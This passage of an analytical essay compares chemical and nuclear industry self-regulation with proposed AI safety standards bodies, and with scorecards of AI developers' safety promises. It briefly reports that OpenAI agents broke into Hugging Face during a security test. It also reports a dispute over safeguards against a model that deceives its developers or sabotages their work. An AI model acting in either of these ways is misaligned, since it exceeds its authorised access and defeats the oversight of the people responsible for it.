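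The method fails if the push affects pollution other than through membership. Dow might develop a cleaner process in New Jersey, for example, and then use it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume this rarely happens. Their statistical tests could have detected some bad instruments but could not prove that these were good. In the Dow example, the Louisiana plant would get cleaner for reasons unrelated to the programme. That error would make membership look better than it was, so it cannot explain why members seemed to pollute more.

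### Fewer accidents

After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that the drilling industry copy Responsible Care, although nobody had yet tested whether the programme prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* later tested this and found much more favourable results than the same two economists had found for pollution.

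The data cover 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and include 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. But if companies with dangerous plants were the most likely to join, we can't infer much about the programme's effect from this difference.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrument, this time the share of a company's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut those emissions anyway could join at little extra cost and gain good publicity. The equipment used to cut them burns or absorbs gases as they leave the plant, and does not prevent falls or tank explosions. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3% of those that would otherwise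 have happened.

A second method, called matching, compared each member's plants with plants outside the programme that looked about equally likely to be in it, based on characteristics such as size and branch of industry. This gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so the estimate implies that the rate was roughly 30% lower than it would have been without the programme. That reduction would still save an estimated $180 million a year.

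Matching can adjust only for recorded differences. If the companies that joined were less careful than their data showed, matching would compare their plants with safer ones and understate the programme's benefit. The instrument is meant to correct for such hidden differences, which could explain why it gives a larger estimate. But that estimate depends heavily on a single instrument, and companies that emit a lot of hazardous air pollutants may run different processes, with different accident risks. The estimate is also imprecise. In a presentation of the study, the effect was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. There was no significant effect on fatal accidents alone, of which there were only about a hundred. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the evidence does not support a figure nearly as exact as 69.3%.

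This result supports the scholars who thought a programme could work without expelling anyone. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that Responsible Care drew senior managers' attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, leading companies pressured the others at regional meetings, and plants had to inspect themselves.

### Why pollution did not fall too

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what companies stood to gain. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Preventing one may require little more than attention from managers, and workers are glad to help because their lives are at risk. Cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or buying expensive equipment, while much of the benefit goes to people downwind. On this account, Responsible Care got companies to do things they had neglected,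 even though these were already in their interest.

This is an inference from the two results, and neither study tested it directly, but some other evidence is consistent with it. Nash describes interviews by a team of researchers at 16 mid-sized member companies. The companies' responses inside their own plants ranged from filing descriptions of what they already did to changing how the whole business worked. But all 16 had become stricter with the distributors who carried and sold their chemicals. An accident on a distributor's lorry could damage the manufacturer's name, and the distributor would bear much of the cost of preventing it. The share-price studies by Armour and colleagues and by Karpoff and colleagues are also consistent with the inference, since investors did not seem to expect companies to lose business over harm to strangers.

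However, preventing accidents benefited companies more than reducing pollution did, and it was also cheaper. Two outcomes are too few to show which difference mattered, but it would help to know whether members also took cheap steps that benefited only strangers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention a third possibility, that managers gave priority to the safety codes because the programme began as a response to Bhopal. Better public information about accidents is a less likely explanation, because companies had to report both accidents and toxic emissions to the government.

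### When members can lose their place

Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and sell to other businesses, started their own programme in 1991 and enforced it. Nash reports that their association suspended several companies for missing the first deadline for self-assessments. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside examiner, and it later expelled nine more that refused an on-site inspection. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept strict rules. Their suppliers, many of them members of Responsible Care, were inspecting them separately, and a single inspection that every supplier trusted would save a lot of trouble.

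Expulsion can change which companies join. Suppose membership brings any company goodwill worth 10. A careful company already does most of what the code requires, so joining costs it 2 and it gains 8. A careless company would have to spend 15 to comply, but it can pretend to comply for 1. If nobody checks, it gains 9 by pretending, so it has slightly more reason to join than the careful company.

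Now suppose inspectors catch eight in ten pretenders, and a company they catch gets no goodwill and loses 5 from the embarrassment. The careless company can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 1 = −3, so it doesn't join. With these numbers, a careless company expects to lose by joining once inspectors catch more than six in ten. Membership is then what economists call a costly signal, an act that a careless company would lose too much by imitating.

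There is a little evidence that programmes which expel rule-breakers are less likely to attract the dirtier companies. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) summarizes his and Nash's comparison of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the dirtier companies were more likely to join (adverse selection), and in another the cleaner ones were. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox presents the link as speculation, which seems right with only four programmes. The causation could also run the other way, because an association whose members are mostly clean may find it easier to expel the rest.

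Governments run voluntary programmes too, and the evidence on them is just as mixed. In the early 1990s, the EPA's 33/50 programme invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. The economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon concluded in 1999 that the programme had reduced releases. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna disputed this in 2007. Gamper-Rabindran, in an earlier study of her own, found signs that participants in some industries had increased their pollution compared with similar companies outside the programme.

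One possible reason for such a result is that regulators relax as well. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, citing research by Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam on the 33/50 programme, suggest that Responsible Care's members may face fewer inspections, which could help explain their higher pollution. Their own study could not test this. If they are right, the moral hazard comes partly from regulators' trust in members. An inspector who takes membership as a sign of care visits less often, so the company is less likely to be caught taking a shortcut and has less reason to avoid one.

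### The industry's reply

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokeswoman for Georgia-Pacific, a forest products company and programme member, said the company believed in Responsible Care's goals, but she could not give details of how it was complying. The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organization, called the programme ineffective.

The industry had better arguments available. King and Lenox's data ended in 1996 and covered only toxic emissions, while the codes also covered accidents, transport and relations with neighbours. The association had also begun to tighten its rules. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began telling a board committee which companies were lagging. From 1998 members had to publish at least one performance goal and report on their progress. In 2000 the board decided to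 rank all 191 members on parts of their performance, but only members would see the ranking.

King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for his business school, Tuck, that the industry resisted his findings at first but then responded constructively. It replaced the programme's leaders, set up a system for disciplining members and brought in outside verification. He also reports later research in which members were more likely than before to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King has some interest in the reforms' success because he credits his own study with helping to bring them about, though he had also been one of the programme's leading critics.

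### What carries over to AI

AI developers' safety frameworks most directly resemble the codes of Responsible Care in their rules, which mostly describe procedures and leave the company to judge the result. A developer could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model, much as a chemical company could meet the pollution code by saving paper.

If the explanation of the accident and pollution results is correct, a joint programme among AI developers should help most where carelessness hurts the developer itself. It might well make model weights more secure, because a developer has a lot to lose if they are stolen and can learn from its competitors' mistakes. It would probably do less to make a developer hold back a profitable model whose dangers fall on other people. This prediction is based on one industry, and the explanation is uncertain even there.

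Adverse selection may be less of a concern among AI developers than in the chemical industry. Fewer than one in ten of the chemical companies in King and Lenox's study joined Responsible Care, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and refusing to sign a prominent commitment would attract attention. If nearly all of them sign, however, a signature does not help outsiders tell them apart, and researchers have almost nobody to compare the signatories with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem in other concentrated industries, where almost every company adopts a programme at the same time. Moral hazard remains possible even when everyone joins, for example if governments postpone inspections or laws because the companies have made promises.

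The largest difference is that the chemical industry had an emissions register. Companies supplied the figures, and some were no doubt wrong, but the law required them every year from both members and non-members, starting before Responsible Care began. Without the register, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on the members' own assessments and the industry's falling total emissions, both of which would have made the programme look successful. The disclosure laws that now apply to AI developers do not produce data as useful for comparison. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, whereas King and Lenox could express every chemical as an equivalent weight of arsenic.

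Counting disasters would not be a good substitute, because they are too rare. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 observations, each covering one plant for one year, and could only just detect an effect on serious accidents. At one observation per company per year, the twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 would need almost two thousand years to produce as many. Smaller incidents, such as attempted thefts of model weights or safeguard failures that a developer caught in time, would add up much faster. But comparing developers this way would work only if they all had to report incidents by the same definition, and a company that looked harder for incidents would at first appear less safe.

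## When an industry shares one reputation

Responsible Care was meant partly to make chemical companies safer and partly to protect them from the consequences of each other's accidents, since an accident at one company could turn the public and the government against them all. AI developers may be in a similar position. If outsiders judge them as a group, a careful developer can lose trust because of a competitor's mistake, and a careless one can benefit from the others' good reputation.

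### A reputation held in common

The economist Jean Tirole explained in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) how a group comes to have a reputation. Outsiders know only part of each member's past conduct, so they also rely on what they know about the group. Someone who joins a firm known for corruption is under suspicion from the first day and has less to gain from being honest. Tirole wrote that newcomers may suffer from "an original sin of their elders" long after the elders have left.

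Tirole had the members of an organization in mind. In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett applied a similar idea to the companies in an industry, calling their shared reputation a "reputation commons". Barnett and King explain that a commons arises when one company's actions change what observers think of another, and that there is none when observers can judge each company separately.

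The name comes from shared pastures and fisheries, which people tend to overuse because each user gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the harm. Suppose ten companies share a reputation, and one of them can gain 20 from a shortcut that will cause a loss of 50 in trust. If outsiders could tell which company was to blame, it would refuse the shortcut because it would lose the whole 50. But if they blame all ten equally, it takes the shortcut because it loses only 5. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that fishing communities and villages often avoid ruining what they share, but they have to be able to agree on rules, see who breaks them and enforce them.

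Companies can also share a punishment even when everyone knows that some of them are innocent. The US government could not work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. The economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more on the stock market than the company making the recall. General Motors might have been expected to gain, since it sold to the same customers.

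### What one accident cost the other companies

Barnett and King used share prices to measure the chemical industry's shared reputation. Their sample was 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks, and kept 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other important news about the company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

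Barnett and King compared each share's price change with the change expected from the market's movement, as Armour and colleagues did with British firms. Suppose a share normally rises 3% when the market rises 2%. If it rises only 1% on such a day, just after an accident at another company, the accident may have lowered its price by about 2%. Barnett and King added up these gaps over the five days after each accident, for every company except the one that had the accident.

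Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. The companies that had the accidents lost 1.01% on average over the whole period, so in the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care, companies uninvolved in an accident lost a similar percentage.

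The rise after Bhopal is less certain than the fall. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal and 17% from the years between Bhopal and the programme, which implies roughly four accidents in the first period and sixteen in the second. There are 30,751 observations, but hundreds of them record different shares moving on the same few days. Share prices also move for many reasons, and over five days a typical share strayed from its predicted value by nearly ten percentage points.

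After 1989, members' shares held up no better than non-members' when another company had an accident, so investors apparently did not treat membership as a sign of quality. But the reaction to accidents at members' own plants did change. These accidents had once hurt other companies' shares by about 0.8 percentage points more than accidents at non-members did, and under Responsible Care that difference disappeared. The programme members had paid for therefore protected the whole industry, including competitors who had not joined.

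### Why investors grew calmer

King and Lenox had already found that Responsible Care's members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other companies. Together, the two studies suggest that an industry programme may calm outsiders without making the industry cleaner. Barnett and King come close to saying this when they propose that such programmes may work by encouraging companies to talk to their neighbours and the press, whatever the companies' performance. Responsible Care's members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising.

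Barnett and King tested a more innocent possible explanation, that Bhopal had faded from memory, and found that the time since Bhopal explained nothing further. Another possible explanation is that in 1990 Congress ordered new rules on preventing chemical accidents, which made another accident less likely to bring a costly surprise. But that should have calmed investors about accidents at any company, and their reactions to accidents at non-members barely changed.

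A better defence of the programme is that members had become safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates range from about 30% to 69% fewer serious accidents, the same kind of event that Barnett and King studied. Investors were reacting to explosions, whereas the evidence that members made no progress concerns emissions. So the two studies do not show that anyone was fooled. An investor who saw a member's accident in the 1990s as bad luck rather than a sign of a reckless industry may well have been right.

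But nobody tested whether the programme prevented accidents until after 2010, so if investors were right, they had little evidence for it. They might have been just as calm if the programme had offered only plant tours. Tours can also inform people honestly, and neighbours who already know that a plant handles chlorine learn less from a leak. Barnett and King did not measure what companies told people or whether it was true, so their data cannot show whether the industry informed the public or just soothed it.

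In either case, outsiders' calm is poor evidence that an industry is safe. It also gave chemical companies much less reason to press their competitors to be careful, because each accident no longer took 1% off every company's shares.

### Hostages of each other

The American nuclear industry faced the same problem and built a much stricter organization. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its first chairman said they had realized that an event at any plant would affect all the others, and that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this idea.

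The institute inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies. It also grades the plants. The public does not see the grades, but the institute discusses them with the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know it is badly run.

Several conditions helped. There were only a few dozen operators, and all of them joined. They mostly sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state regulators set to cover their costs, so a company could teach another how to run its reactor without losing customers. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency with its own inspectors at every plant, could shut a plant down.

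Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much that last condition mattered. The institute had criticized the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's criticism carried enough weight to help push out the owner's top executives only after the closure had shown what could follow such criticism.

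It is hard to say how much safer the institute made the industry. Emergency shutdowns of reactors fell steeply in the 1980s and 1990s, but every operator had joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the Commission was tightening its own rules in the same years. The case for the institute therefore rests largely on Rees's interviews and histories of particular plants, which are good evidence of how the inspections worked but weak evidence of how many accidents they prevented. The institute and the Commission also both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had, over several years, eaten a hole almost right through the lid of the reactor vessel.

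The evidence on competition is better. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the others and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. So protection from competition may matter less than it seems, at least once inspectors and a strong regulator are in place. But a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, which gives even an owner who cares only about profit a reason to avoid safety problems, whereas an AI developer usually earns more by releasing a model than by delaying it.

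### A standards body for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

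The AI body would set a capability threshold, and any developer whose model crossed it would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, any frontier model would have to pass them before being sold in the United States, wherever it was developed and whether or not its weights were public. Less capable models would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the funding, but the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. In a serious situation, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

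The proposal won wide support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers and reports that Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded more warmly than usual. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a stronger body, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

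Neither plan got through the White House that summer. A draft executive order on a supervised body stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. By late September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. This plan was separate from the voluntary accord that developers signed with the White House the same month.

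According to the financial journalist 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority was meant to support outside testing before release, decide how developers should report safety incidents, spell out what their earlier voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. Meta and most developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had specified its enforcement powers.

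Without such powers, the authority would be less like FINRA than the comparison suggests. The law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. Under the plans reported in September, a developer that left the new authority would lose only the goodwill of membership, which is about all a chemical company lost by leaving Responsible Care.

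Even FINRA has often been lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement who thought its fines were so low that some large brokers would rather pay them occasionally than spend the money to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none. A consulting firm that works on investors' lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

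### How far AI developers resemble nuclear operators

AI developers do seem vulnerable to each other's failures, at least politically. Business customers know whose model they are buying and can switch to another, but lawmakers and the public are more likely to judge the whole industry. A law passed after one developer's disaster would bind the others. 李 reports that the push for a standards body became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and code, during a security test. Google and Anthropic also took part in the talks, although the incident was OpenAI's.

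A developer can also affect its rivals' reputations by what it says. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that Amodei's constant talk of safety implies that the whole industry is unsafe. She notes that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flying or maintenance work, in case passengers thought of crashes. This is sound marketing advice, but if AI developers followed it, outsiders would know less about the risks while the industry's shared reputation improved.

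The other conditions from the nuclear industry hold less well for AI. There are few leading developers, but the number can change quickly, whereas a rival nuclear plant needs a licence and takes many years to build. In the same month as Hassabis's proposal, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that Kahn describes as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The leading developers also compete for the same customers, in what Hassabis calls an "extremely intense" race.

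That makes peer inspection awkward. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Musk called for the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill, and would be less inclined than a paid consultant to overlook a fault. But they also have a reason to exaggerate faults and delay a competitor's launch, and they could learn something valuable from examining an unreleased model. Nuclear engineers who visited other companies' plants had little to gain from exaggerating faults or from what they saw. It would probably be wiser for rivals to design the tests together and let someone else run them.

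AI developers most clearly lack a regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom. No American agency licenses AI models as the Commission licenses reactors, and Kahn notes that the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected licensing. Kahn also quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, as saying that he understood the practical case for a voluntary system but wanted a clear plan for making it compulsory. The nuclear history supports his view, because the institute, though created by the industry, worked from the start alongside an agency that could close a plant.

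### Incumbents, antitrust and outsiders

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that will keep competitors out. Olson reports that David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley have warned that a slowdown arranged by the leaders could preserve their lead. The companies would define what counts as a frontier model, and a trillion-dollar company can afford a month of testing more easily than a start-up can. Hassabis's answers are the exemption for less capable models and the open-source seats on the board. The exemption would protect most small companies, but not one that has just built a model good enough to threaten the leaders, which is the case the critics care about. Independent control of the threshold and the tests would be a better answer, but the September plan leaves both to the industry's own body.

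Antitrust law is a more technical obstacle. If competitors agree to delay their products, or to shut out a company that won't cooperate, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. Fear of this was one reason Responsible Care was so gentle with its members. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would help a little by creating a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023, to detect Chinese competitors copying their models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026).

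An antitrust exemption for sharing information might not cover an agreement to slow down. Yet an industry body could do the most good by arranging a joint slowdown, because a developer that would never hold back a model alone might do so if its rivals had to as well. Government supervision would make such an agreement legally safer, since American courts have been reluctant to apply antitrust law to conduct that the SEC closely supervises. If the three companies went ahead without oversight, they would lose both this protection and the threat that made the nuclear institute's criticism effective.

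The hardest objection is about developers who never join. Many American businesses use Chinese models with public weights because they are cheap, and Olson expects some of these businesses to revolt if the government restricts the models. Hassabis's compulsory stage would cover foreign models sold in the United States, and Kahn adds that strict American tests might become the world's standard, as many countries already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's drug decisions. But the tests would not cover a dangerous model that a government built for its own army and did not sell in the United States.

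Political rivals can still cooperate, however. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators and began inspecting each other's plants. They had seen the accident turn people against reactors in countries that had nothing to do with it. Chinese and American AI developers may have as much to fear from each other's accidents, but unlike the nuclear operators, they also compete for customers.

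## How AI developers earn a safety reputation, and how well it matches their record

Among outsiders, Anthropic has a reputation for caution and Elon Musk's xAI for a lack of it. A bank or ministry that cannot inspect either company may still choose between them based on these impressions, so it matters where those reputations come from. Much of the information behind them comes from the developers themselves.

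### What the reputation is made of

Part of a developer's safety reputation comes from its history. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Leaving a successful company is a sacrifice, so their departure is some evidence of the founders' commitment to safety. It is weaker evidence about the company today, which has since taken billions of dollars from investors and hired thousands of people who made no such sacrifice.

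Published research is harder to fake, because other scientists can read it and try to repeat it. But a company can publish excellent safety research and ignore it when it builds its products. A system card, the report a developer issues with a new model, is more directly about the product because it describes the tests the company ran on that model and the results, though the company decides what to include.

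A developer gains reputation from employing well-known researchers and loses some of it when they leave. Outsiders can learn a good deal from a resignation in protest, since the person has seen how the company works and usually gives up money to go. The absence of protest is weaker evidence, because staff may have a financial reason to stay quiet. In 2024 journalists discovered that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

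Then there is what leaders say in interviews and before parliaments, which costs them almost nothing.

Governments have relied mainly on written promises. When the White House collected commitments from AI companies in 2023, the companies said they would follow them until regulation covered the same issues. Business customers can read system cards and question the developer before signing a contract. Recruits often know the research and some of the people who did it. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. That pattern fits Anthropic's reputation, but the company's rapid growth might explain it just as well. Most of the public sees only the news and perhaps an occasional ranking of developers.

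In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed, which suggests that the distrust isn't just due to unfamiliarity. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of people who at least somewhat trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. These surveys predate the embarrassments of 2026, and they covered companies as a group, not individual developers.

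### Scoring the White House promises

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their promises. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models and whether it limits which employees can access the model weights. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

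The average company scored 52% in the published version of Wang and colleagues' paper and 53% in the first preprint. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 indicators (83%). Anthropic had 24, Google 23 and Apple only four. The one-indicator gap between OpenAI and Anthropic means very little, given so many initial disagreements.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study doesn't show that most of the industry leaves its weights unguarded, because a company that published nothing about its security scored zero even if that security was superb. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required a company to publish anything. Some of the sixteen also hardly train models of their own, and Meta was at that time giving away the weights of its best ones.

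The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that it is often fair to treat silence as failure. Suppose buyers know that every seller knows the quality of its goods and could easily prove it. The best seller will prove it. Buyers then assume that anyone still silent is worse than the best, so the second-best seller has a reason to speak up too, and this continues until only the worst seller gains nothing by talking. The argument works well for one of the other low scores. Half the companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and a company that offers such a reward has a reason to publicize it, since few people will report flaws for a reward they haven't heard of.

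The argument is weaker for weight security, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so it must be possible to publish some information. For example, a company could say it has a programme for detecting dishonest employees without explaining how to evade it.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Labelling AI-generated sound and pictures was the best-kept commitment, with an average score of 92%, but only eight of the companies made models that produced either. Most of the rest passed because they had nothing to label. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organizations, even though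 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but this is also advertising, and they would surely have done it without a promise to the White House.

### Grades from a campaigning institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, looks much more severe. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence up to June 3 and gave it to seven outside experts, who assigned the grades. Anthropic got the highest, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

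All three leaders got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for "existential safety", which mostly means plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No developer got more than a D+ in that category.

The institute is not a neutral examiner, because it also campaigns for stricter laws. It organized the 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. It also organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, though a careful company could disagree with it. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. The five companies that did took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or the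 answers may have given the reviewers more to praise.

The reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, so one could treat a weak whistleblowing policy as a serious matter while another nearly ignored it. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't work out what would have raised OpenAI's C to a C+. Any fixed set of weights would also have reflected somebody's opinion, and the reviewers know the subject. But Anthropic's C+ means it falls well short of what seven experts, several of them prominent in warning about AI, think necessary. A reader who worries less about extreme risks might grade more leniently.

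Only four developers appear in both studies:

| Developer | Wang and colleagues, share of indicators met | Future of Life Institute, grade and score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

Meta scores respectably in the White House study and poorly in the index because the two measure different things. The White House study gives a company a point for showing that it took a step it had promised, and a modest step can earn as much as a large one. The index's reviewers judged the quality of the work and also considered reported harm. One of them called Meta "notorious" for its record on children's safety.

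The four rank in nearly the same order in both studies, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both relied heavily on documents the developers had written. A company with a large and diligent publications team would do well in each. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful and that it could not assess spending on the protection of model weights. The scorecards are therefore most useful for judging whether a developer reports much, and somewhat useful for judging how it tests. They provide almost no information about weight security. On holding back a dangerous model, they can mostly compare only promises, several of which the leading developers have since weakened.

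### Three promises and what became of them

Following one promise over time can reveal more than a single score covering thirty promises. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping control of AI much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years. AI researchers compete for chips more than for anything else, so this looked like a costly signal.

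Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Several people told the magazine *Fortune* that the team had never received close to 20%. That August, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the entire company.

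This was a different promise, because "safety work" can include filters that stop a chatbot from being rude, which a company would pay for anyway. The original wording also let the company spread the computing power over four years however it liked, even leaving most of it to the end. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle how much the team got. But the person best placed to know complained publicly as he left, and I can think of few stronger kinds of evidence available to outsiders.

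Google's case is smaller. The White House commitments include publishing a report with safety test results for each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a report until about three weeks later. The first version was six pages long, and critics said it lacked detail. That summer, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a similar promise it made at a summit in Seoul.

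Google replied that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that it was keeping its commitments. It added that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The tests may well have been thorough, but the report came out after people had started using the model, so it couldn't help them decide whether to use it. Google's score in the White House study doesn't reflect any of this, because the study's evidence ends three months before the release.

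The third dispute is about what a promise meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as the first to reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this level required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California's law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group thought OpenAI might also have broken the law.

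OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. (Encode's founder is one of the seven reviewers for the *AI Safety Index*, so a developer's critics and graders can overlap.) California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

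OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* reports no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High level, but the company treated it as High to be safe. OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement, and concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. It may have had good technical reasons for the difference. Still, a company that finds an ambiguity in its own rules just as it wants to release a model would be more convincing if it had corrected the wording earlier, or followed the stricter reading until it did.

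### The price of owning up

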